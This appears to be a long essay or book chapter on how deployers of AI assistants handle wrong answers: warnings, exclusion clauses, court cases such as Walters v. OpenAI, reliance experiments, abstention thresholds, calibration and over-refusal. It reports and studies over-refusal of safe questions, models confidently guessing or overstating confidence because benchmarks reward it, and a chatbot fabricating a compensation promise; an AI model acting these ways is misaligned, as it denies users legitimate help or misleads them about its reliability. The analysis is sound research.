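If physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, that figure falls to about 0.6%. These calculations assume that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that the physicians notice every error. For the first 100 patients, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. From the 101st patient onwards, physicians can only find the mistake afterwards, and the patient's safety depends on how quickly somebody acts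 on it.

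## Warning users and limiting what they rely on

Even a system with a narrow scope gives some wrong answers, so most deployers display a warning ("This assistant can make mistakes"), an exclusion clause ("We accept no liability for anything our assistant tells you") or both. A warning can limit liability only by changing what users believe, while an exclusion clause is meant to apply whatever they believe, so they affect different parts of a legal claim.

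| Claim | What a warning can affect | What an exclusion clause can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation, brought by a customer | Whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer | Whether the deployer has to pay, and how much |
| Defamation, brought by the person the answer describes | Whether readers took the answer as fact | Nothing, because that person agreed to no terms |
| Misleading consumers, brought by a regulator | The overall impression customers get | Nothing, and the clause may itself break the law |

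A warning to the user does little to protect a third person whom the answer defames. That person does not see the warning and usually does not know that the answer exists, so their protection depends on whether the user takes the warning seriously. The same warning can also help to defeat the defamed person's claim in court.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated US radio shows about gun rights. His friend Frederick Riehl edits the gun-rights website AmmoLand and in 2023 sat on the board of a campaign group, the Second Amendment Foundation. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued Washington State's attorney general over how his office had investigated it, and Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. The fullest account of what followed is OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which draws on the chat logs and Riehl's testimony.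 The brief argues OpenAI's side, and OpenAI chose which parts of the testimony to quote.

Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into the chat and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat, pasted only a link to the complaint, and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations. His version of ChatGPT had no internet access, and it replied that it could not read documents online. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT produced a summary about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of the foundation. Riehl gave the link once more and asked whether ChatGPT could read the document. It answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT supplied one. Walters had never held either post, and the real complaint had nothing to do with him.

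OpenAI had warned Riehl in several places. A notice appeared when users signed up or logged in. The terms of use, which Riehl accepted in January and again that day when he bought a subscription, told users to evaluate the accuracy of the output. A line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had also seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional" answers before.

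Riehl searched for news of the embezzlement and found none, and the case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. The head of the foundation told him the story was "completely made up". He published nothing. The next day he and Walters both re-entered his prompts, and neither could reproduce the error. Walters sued OpenAI a month later.

Riehl admitted in his deposition that he had known the summary was wrong and had not believed it. But he also testified that for a time he suspected ChatGPT was describing another lawsuit against Walters, which it had found in files that were not public. OpenAI argued in a footnote that no reasonable user would have thought so. The testimony matters more than a footnote suggests, because Riehl had months of experience with ChatGPT and had both the warnings and the real complaint in front of him, yet still went looking for a second lawsuit.

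On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* sets out her three grounds, each enough to end the case.

- **No defamatory meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts. Cason relied on OpenAI's disclaimers, on ChatGPT's own statements that it could not open the link and knew nothing after September 2021, and on Riehl's admission.
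- **No fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a system known to make things up, but Cason held that this would amount to strict liability. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. He could not.
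- **No damages.** Walters testified that the output had not harmed him. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

Walters lost on fault after bringing no evidence of carelessness. In Moffatt's case it was the defendant, Air Canada, that lost after bringing no evidence of its care.

The ruling on meaning depends heavily on who was reading. Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot about a job applicant, gets a plausible paragraph about embezzlement and rejects the applicant. The recruiter sees the same warning under the text box that Riehl saw, but has no document to compare with the answer, no warning in the chat that the system cannot access its source, and little reason to spend an hour and a half checking. A court could accept everything Cason wrote about Riehl and still find for the applicant.

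### Whether a warning should be enough

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought the suit was so weak that little could be learned from it. But he wrote in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a defamation claim, "this litigation genre is moot". Any company could then block such claims by printing a disclaimer. Goldman also worried about the ruling on fault, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court then judges it, and smaller developers may struggle to meet that standard.

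*Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the ruling, arguing that it gives AI companies a reason to warn users repeatedly and work on reducing errors. The article adds that the ruling gives journalists a reason to check what chatbots tell them, because a newspaper that repeats a chatbot's falsehood is much easier to sue than the chatbot's maker.

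This defence works only if Goldman's condition does not hold, meaning that a warning alone is not enough to defeat a claim. Reducing errors helps a company when a court examines how careful it was, but a court that dismisses the claim because of a warning need not examine that. The argument about journalists also has a gap. The victim of a false accusation can sue a newspaper that prints it, but a job applicant will probably never sue a recruiter who quietly acts on one, because the applicant does not learn of it.

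Courts elsewhere may give warnings less weight. Writing about the case for Inforrm in July 2026, the lawyer Nataly Tedone suggested that as people trust AI systems more, they will more often treat the answers as fact, despite disclaimers. She thought an English claimant in Walters's position would probably struggle anyway, because a statement made to one person who disbelieves it can hardly cause serious harm to a reputation. The Munich court that ruled against Google in 2026 did not accept as a defence that users could check the sources.

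### The Hangzhou ruling

In China, a warning has helped a company by counting as part of the care the law requires. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang used a general-purpose chatbot to look up a university. According to Sixth Tone, the chatbot described a campus that did not exist and kept repeating the claim. (City News Service reports instead that Liang asked about a sibling's application and the chatbot gave the wrong location for the main campus.) As Liang argued with it, the chatbot generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

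The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The lawyers Seagull Song and Wang Mo date the ruling to December 2025 in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). They cite a notice in which the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had already taken effect, so the January 2026 date given by Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, must be wrong.

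On the promise, the court held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot make a binding declaration itself. It also found that the system was not the company's agent and that nothing suggested the company had programmed it to offer compensation. The court added that a user could not reasonably treat such a statement as the company's commitment. This reasoning would help an airline much less if it had set up its assistant to approve refunds.

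The court then had to choose a standard for the false information. It classified the chatbot as a service and not a product, so the claimant had to prove fault. As CTILS describes it, the company had three duties:

- to review toxic, harmful or illegal content strictly;
- to tell users prominently that answers come from an AI system and may be wrong, with a further warning on professional questions that affect someone's safety or property;
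- to use the accuracy measures that are normal in the industry, and stronger ones in fields such as health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

The company had put notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places in the interface, and it proved that it had several layers of safeguards. The court did not expect the company to check every answer, which it considered technically unfeasible for a system that takes questions on any subject. Liang had shown no actual loss, so the ruling does not settle whether the company would be liable if a false answer injured someone.

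In the Georgia case, the warnings mattered because they affected how one reader understood the answer. In the Hangzhou case, the company had a duty to warn its users and would probably have been at fault if it hadn't. It also needed the accuracy measures, so a disclaimer alone would not have been enough. In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai interprets recent rulings in China, Germany and the United States as showing that courts increasingly hold providers responsible for managing the risk of false answers. That interpretation fits the Hangzhou court's reasoning better than its result, since the provider won.

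### Why exclusion clauses often fail

An exclusion clause binds only people who agreed to it, and it may be unenforceable even against them. Many legal systems restrict such clauses in consumer contracts because customers rarely read and cannot negotiate them, while the business can manage the risk. In the United Kingdom, an unfair term does not bind a consumer.

In Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025), the lawyers P Sivakumar and Dillion Chua apply two rules in Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act to chatbots. A business can exclude liability for loss caused by its own negligence only if the term is reasonable, and it cannot use fine print to deliver a service substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected. They argue that if a company's customer service chatbot promises a refund, the company cannot disown the promise in its terms.

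Their argument about expectations is persuasive because it depends on the job the company gave the chatbot. Their argument about negligence is weaker. In September 2025 the High Court penalised a lawyer for filing invented citations without checking them, and they conclude from this that a bank is arguably negligent if its chatbot makes unverified statements. But a lawyer owes duties to the court and has time to check a document before filing it, whereas a bank cannot have staff read every reply before it goes out. A court would more likely ask how well the bank tested the system.

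It can be hard to tell a warning from an exclusion clause. "By using this assistant you agree that you do not rely on its answers" is worded like a warning, but it does not tell the user which answers are doubtful. It only gives the company a term to cite if the user later complains. A court that looks at the term's effect may well treat it as an exclusion clause and test whether it is fair.

A clause that no court would enforce can still save a deployer money, because customers who read "we are not responsible for errors" may believe it and drop their claim. The hypothetical airline's clause, which stopped half the claims, would have had this effect whether or not it was valid.

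### Experiments on warnings and reliance

A warning prevents losses only if it changes what users do. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies and distinguished between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which such studies tend to conflate. A user can doubt an answer and still act on it. Nearly all the studies measured whether people acted on an answer, but only eight also looked at doubt or checking. General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to deploy, but in the review they had the weakest and most mixed effects.

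The most direct test of a warning is a randomised trial, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026). It gave 186 fourth-year medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that favoured the other. Half the students also saw a prominent notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. These students also trusted the advice so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. Airline passengers asking about airline rules may be far more trusting.

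Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did find an effect on one of two tasks. They recruited 400 people online, who answered two logic questions from an American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Each person answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and answered again. The researchers gave good and bad advice about equally often. One group received the plain advice, and the others received it in one of three altered forms. The table covers the logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

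| Form of the advice | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer added | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 63% |

The disclaimer began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". People who saw it followed wrong advice less often without losing the benefit of correct advice. Highlighting and implied answers also made people reject more wrong advice, but people seemed to reject more correct advice too. Bo and her colleagues divided the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

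That result was the only significant one among the twelve comparisons of this ratio that Bo and colleagues made, across both tasks and three ways of scoring the jar estimates. One result at that level among twelve could easily be chance. None of the three forms significantly improved the ratio on the jars.

There is little good evidence on where to put a warning. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory survey, collected 378 ratings from 52 people of short texts about finance, medicine and AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 when the text had no disclaimer, 3.23 when it had a small one at the end, 3.40 when it had a bold one at the end and 3.26 when it had a banner at the top. The differences were not significant, and the measure itself is doubtful because people gave the 3.12 rating to a disclaimer that was not there. One respondent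 reported trusting the text more because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. A warning could backfire if many users react that way, but a single comment cannot show how many do.

Repeating the same warning is probably the greater problem for a deployer, and these experiments barely test its effect. Half the participants in Bo's experiment finished in under ten minutes. Bo and colleagues expect users to learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, as hospital staff learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

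Expressing doubt in the answer itself has a much larger effect. In Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people answering trivia questions could take a model's answer or look it up themselves. They relied on the model's answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". The published rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase, but the gap is too wide to be noise.

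Wording with this much influence is useful only if it matches how likely the answer is to be correct. If a model hedges every answer, it discourages people from relying on its correct ones too. Sounding sure of a wrong answer does more damage than giving no indication of confidence. Blanchard and his co-authors cite 2025 experiments in which matching a model's stated confidence to its internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

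Helping people check answers also seems to work better than reminding them to check. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the same experiment linked source citations to less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. But Moffatt still relied on Air Canada's chatbot even though it linked to the correct page. In a 2023 study in the review, people who were told where a system tended to fail caught more of its errors in three fields.

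### Disappearing medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested whether models add their own warnings to medical answers, as a deployer may assume a licensed model will. Between February and April 2025, they asked models released from 2022 onwards 500 patient questions, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model said something like "I am not qualified to give medical advice", so telling the user to see a doctor did not count.

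The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain, but the share also fell in each later year.

For medical images, Sharma and her co-authors report a similar fall, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and the simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%.

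The disclaimers were also poorly matched to risk. Across all years, they appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can kill within hours.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date, but the lesson for deployers still holds. Sharma and colleagues used the models through the interface that developers sell to other companies, which does not show the fixed notice that ChatGPT users see under the text box. A clinic that builds on a model through this interface and adds no warning may leave its patients without one.

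The general notice had little effect in the trial with medical students, so losing "I am not a doctor" may not have harmed many patients. It would be far worse to lose a warning such as "chest pain with breathlessness is an emergency", but the study did not count sentences of that kind. In either case, the deployer can no longer argue that the answer itself told the patient not to rely on it.

### Writing and testing a warning

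A useful warning shows users, before they act, which detail may be wrong and how to check it. An airline could print this under an answer about bereavement fares: "You may need to apply before you travel. Check this rule before you pay." The warning should link directly to the rule, not to the top of a long policy page. A general notice that the user is talking to an AI system can stay at the top of the screen, but the deployer should not expect it to change what users do.

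Warning users to check every answer takes up their time. Suppose a check takes a dollar's worth of the user's time and always catches an error, and an error costs $60. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one answer in 60 is wrong. Perhaps one answer in 500 about baggage limits is wrong, so a warning there wastes users' time and leads them to skip the next one. If an error costs $600, checking is worthwhile when more than one answer in 600 is wrong.

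A deployer's advertising has to match its warnings. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation that promotes its assistant as reliable invites people to treat the answers as already checked. American regulators have also acted against the advertising itself, requiring the company DoNotPay to pay $193,000 after it marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence.

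To test a warning, the deployer can recruit people to carry out realistic tasks, such as booking a trip to a funeral on a fixed budget, and randomly choose which of them see the warning. The deployer should plant errors in some of the answers, so real customers should not take part. The deployer records who opens the source, who finds the error and who acts on it. It also has to record how often people abandon correct answers, because a warning that made people distrust every answer would seem to work if all the answers in the test were wrong.

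Such tests need more people than most teams would guess. In Bo's experiment, people followed wrong advice on the logic questions 56% of the time without a disclaimer and 44% with one. A deployer needs about 270 people in each group, each facing one wrong answer, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Retesting some of them over several weeks would show whether the warning still works once it is familiar.

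Ivy Liang advises providers to keep every version of their on-screen warnings so they can later prove what a user saw. Results from testing the warnings belong in the same file, though they can also count against the deployer. If the tests showed that people acted on wrong answers just as often with the warning as without it, a court judging the deployer's care could ask why the deployer kept relying on the warning.

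## Setting when the system declines

A deployer can have the system withhold a doubtful answer instead of showing it with a warning and leaving users to decide what to do with it. The system can often apply the rule for a policy refusal before the model writes anything, but an abstention usually requires it to draft the answer first and then check whether its confidence in the answer is high enough to show it.

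Mistaken refusals and abstentions need different fixes. If an airline's assistant refuses to explain how to pack a kitchen knife in checked luggage, the rule is too broad, and a more accurate model will not help. If the assistant abstains on half the questions about flying with a dog, the airline probably needs a clearer page about dogs. The logs should therefore record whether the assistant refused or abstained.

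### Coverage and selective risk

When a system can decline questions, its *coverage* is the share it answers, and its *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. If it answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%.

Coverage (the share of questions a model answers) and accuracy on those questions are each misleading without the other. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to fewer than 5%, against 72%. The first may not be better at judging when to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its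 most confident 5% of answers. A fair comparison therefore measures both models' accuracy at the same coverage.

Lowering selective risk always reduces coverage. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the minimum share of questions a system must decline. If a share μ of all its answers is wrong and the deployer wants at most a share α of the answers given to be wrong, that minimum is (μ − α)/(1 − α). Reducing the share of wrong answers from 24% to 10% requires declining at least 15.6% of questions. The hypothetical airline, whose assistant gets 5% wrong, would have to decline at least 4% of questions to reach 1%. These minimums assume that the system withholds only wrong answers, but real systems withhold right ones too.

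*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on this trade-off back to 1970 and distinguishes ambiguous inputs from novel ones. If an airline's baggage price depends on the fare, "How much is a second bag?" is ambiguous, and the assistant should ask which fare the passenger has instead of declining. A question about bringing a beehive on board may be unlike anything in the airline's tests, in which case declining is safer.

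### Where a confidence score comes from

To decide when to abstain, the system needs a score for how likely each answer is to be right. The score that takes the least computation comes from the model's own output. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a probability, so the system can average these probabilities over the answer. But "C$50", "50 Canadian dollars" and "fifty dollars" split the probability between them, so the score can be low even when nearly all the probability is on the same amount.

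Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary, so different wordings of one fact count as agreement. Repeated asking takes several times as much computing, and it misses any error the model makes every time, such as one copied from an outdated page.

A deployer can also train a *verifier*, a separate model that learns from examples of right and wrong answers. Some verifiers read only the text. Others, called probes, read the main model's internal activity, but companies that sell access to closed models rarely expose it. Finally, a deployer can ask the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100.

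The choice of score makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues tested three open models on three sets of factual questions. Of the answers withheld, 59% were wrong when the score used token probabilities and 85% when it used semantic entropy. The figure was 84% for TruthRL, a method that trains the model to abstain. TruthRL still gave fewer wrong answers than semantic entropy when both answered the same share of questions, because the training had improved the answers.

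Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to be accurate and used a separate probe to decide when to decline. At equal coverage, selective risk was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, though TruthRL did as well or better in 10 of 27 comparisons. The main benefit for a deployer is that it can adjust when the system declines refund questions by editing one threshold outside the model, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards barely changed its coverage. One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, which is very small by current standards, so the exact gaps may not carry over to larger models.

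### Checking the score

A score is *calibrated* if answers scored at 90% are right 90% of the time. To check this, the deployer takes answers that staff have marked right or wrong, sorts them into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share that was right. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

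Models differ widely in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's accuracy was much closer to its stated confidence. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found median calibration errors of only 0.066 to 0.075 for three recent Claude models, but it tested them on labelling text, which is a narrower task than answering the public.

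A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not separate right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a system that is right 80% of the time and rates every answer at 80%, which has no calibration error. The *Brier score* penalizes such a system. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. This system scores 0.16, while one that rated every right answer at 100% and every wrong one at 0% would score 0.

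If a model's confidence scores are too high but still rank answers well, the deployer can correct them by replacing each score with the percentage of test answers with that score that were right. This does little for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave almost all its answers scores between 90 and 100.

Confidence scores also tend to be less reliable on harder questions, where users most need them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested one task at four levels of difficulty. Models were underconfident at the easiest level, stating 80.5% confidence when they had a 92% chance of being right, but became increasingly overconfident as the task got harder. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions written in many languages and cultures, found that most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time even when they stated more than 90% confidence. If an airline corrects its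 scores using routine baggage questions, the corrected score for an unusual question could therefore still be badly wrong.

### Deriving the threshold

The earlier comparison between answering and refusing a whole class of questions also works for a single answer. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, B the value of a right answer to the user, L the loss from a wrong one and c the cost of a refusal. Answering is better when

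pB − (1 − p)L > −c, or p > (L − c)/(B + L).

In the airline example B is $3, L is $60 and c is $2, so the assistant should answer when p is above 58/63, or about 0.92. (Setting B = 0 and L = 1 gives the classic rule from 1970, known as Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states as declining when the best answer's probability is at most 1 − c.)

The airline may not count these costs as its customers do, and its threshold then moves.

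| What the airline counts | B | L | c | It answers when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything its customers gain and lose | $3 | $60 | $2 | 0.92 |
| The value of right answers and the full loss from wrong ones, but not the cost of refusals | $3 | $60 | $0 | 0.95 |
| The value of answers and the cost of refusals, but only the 2% of losses that customers claim | $3 | $1.20 | $2 | Below 0, so it answers everything |
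| Only the claims it pays | $0 | $1.20 | $0 | 1, so it refuses everything |

Liability can thus make a system refuse too often or too rarely. A law that made the airline pay for every loss from a wrong answer, but let it refuse for free, would push its confidence threshold for answering towards 0.95. The airline would then withhold an answer with a 94% chance of being right, even though such an answer costs users $0.78 on average and a refusal costs them $2. When few customers claim, the result depends on what else the airline cares about. It answers too freely if it wants satisfied customers but expects few of them to sue, and it refuses too often if its lawyers set the threshold and nobody represents the people it turns away.

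An inaccurate confidence score can do more harm than inaccurate cost estimates. With a threshold of 0.92 on stated confidence, the airline would show almost every answer from a model with 98% stated confidence and 82% accuracy. Each answer would cost users $8.34 on average, over four times as much as a refusal.

### Why models guess

Models answer when they should abstain partly because of how developers train and score them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it cannot work out a person's birthday that way. The paper shows, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. An airline's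 fee for carrying a surfboard on one route is the same kind of fact, which is one reason to have the system look it up in a document.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but a typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. In the threshold formula, B is then 1 while L and c are 0, so the threshold is zero and the best strategy is always to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident replies to hedged ones, which adds to the pressure to guess.

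*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they should often have declined, for example because the question rested on a false premise. Training models to reason at length made abstention 24% worse on average.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point, declining earns none and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. A test that matched the airline's threshold of 58/63 would deduct 11.6 points for each wrong answer.

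In April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this on four models with 4,326 factual questions (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). They also tested a simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the results when no penalty was stated, as percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong and declined questions are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point.

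| Model | Right / wrong / declined, without the check | Right / wrong / declined, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

Every model got fewer questions right with the check, so each would rank lower on accuracy with it than without it. At the airline's prices, though, the check saves far more than it costs. For every 100 questions put to Gemini 3 Pro, it loses $30 worth of right answers and adds $58 in refusal costs, but prevents $1,140 in losses.

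Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer did not make them decline often enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored lower without the check than they would have by declining every question. So deployers can't rely on an instruction to "answer only if you are 90% sure" to work as a 90% threshold.

Newer models know more and can abstain more. When the testing company Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In the December 2026 standings of *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions answered right and about 12% answered wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the 21% it did not get right. The benchmark calls this share the hallucination rate, and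 for Gemini 4 Carbon it is only 4%.

An assistant can have a low hallucination rate and still not be useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, but it probably declines most of the questions. A deployer choosing between models needs to know each one's coverage and selective risk on the questions its own users ask.

### How often systems refuse safe questions

The typical error in policy refusals is *over-refusal*, declining a question that the system could have answered safely and correctly. Benchmarks measure it with questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a computer process.

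In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) found in August 2026 that current models rarely refuse the questions in many older refusal tests. Jordan counted blocks by the providers' safety classifiers separately from refusals by the models themselves, because nothing a user says next can undo a block. A deployer can try to reduce a model's refusals by rewriting its instructions, but this does not change a classifier that runs outside the model.

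Models also rarely refuse medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of open-ended medical questions in nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu.

A deployer can also cause over-refusal by telling the model what job it is doing. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court could run on its own computers. Telling Llama 3.1 8B that it was working for a supreme court raised its average refusal rate for safe questions across five topics from 17% to 46% in French and from 16% to 52% in German. Qwen 3's refusal rate stayed near zero. Criminal courts have to discuss violence and sexual offences every day, so the extra refusals made Llama less useful for court work.

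Developers' own figures are a poor guide to when a system should decline. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research questions, notes that developers compete on low over-refusal rates, but that no shared evidence supports their claims for scientific work.

### From flat refusals to partial safe answers

A system can also give only the safe part of an answer. OpenAI adopted this approach, which it calls *safe-completion*, for GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models either to answer fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the o3 model fully answered a question about igniting fireworks material from a distance when it read like an engineering problem, but refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously.

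In safe-completion training, the model's reward is based on its reply rather than on the user's question. One grader scores the reply's safety and another its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the two scores multiplied. A reply counts as helpful if it either does what the user asked or offers a useful alternative. A fully safe but unhelpful refusal might score 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and a detailed but dangerous answer 0 × 1 = 0. A safe reply that gives general information and suggests whom to ask might score 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the model learns to give replies like it.

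Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's for prompts that could serve good or bad purposes and 10 points higher for malicious ones. Human reviewers also compared the two models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's replies and 85% of o3's as safe, and found GPT-5's reply more helpful in 56% of cases and o3's in 32%.

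GPT-5 was also a better model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. A controlled experiment does, because its two models differed only in their safety training. Reviewers rated 90% of replies safe with safe-completion and 87% with refusal training. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%. OpenAI ran all these tests itself. An automated grader also found that the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe replies to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. The gain in helpfulness looks solid, but the safety gain in the controlled experiment was small.

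GPT-5's unsafe replies tended to be less harmful than those of the older model, o3. On questions related to biological weapons, graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies to be of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI designed the method to prevent misuse, but a deployer can apply the same idea to professional advice. An assistant that cannot tell a passenger whether to fly after surgery can still explain which questions are on the airline's medical form and who has to sign it. Later work such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and safe alternatives.

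Better refusals also raise the threshold for answering fully, so the assistant should decline more often. If a partial answer cuts the cost of a refusal from $2 to $0.50, the airline should answer fully only when p is above 59.5/63, or 0.94. However, the airline may be liable if the partial answer names the wrong form.

### When declining creates a legal risk

A system that gives no answer makes no false statement, so declining defeats most claims for misrepresentation. Common-law courts also generally impose no duty to answer a stranger's question. Declining can itself create liability, however, if a contract or statute obliges the deployer to inform the user. European Union rules, for example, require an airline that cancels a flight to give passengers a written notice of their rights. If the airline relies on its assistant to deliver that notice, a policy of declining questions about compensation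 would put it in breach. The same policy does much less harm if the airline has already emailed the notice.

A duty can also arise during a conversation. A business that starts to help someone may be liable if it then stops and leaves them worse off than if it had never helped. Suppose an assistant guides a passenger through a refund claim for twenty minutes, then declines to continue at the last step, an hour before the deadline. It should at least tell the passenger that the claim is incomplete and where to finish it, and preferably pass the case to staff.

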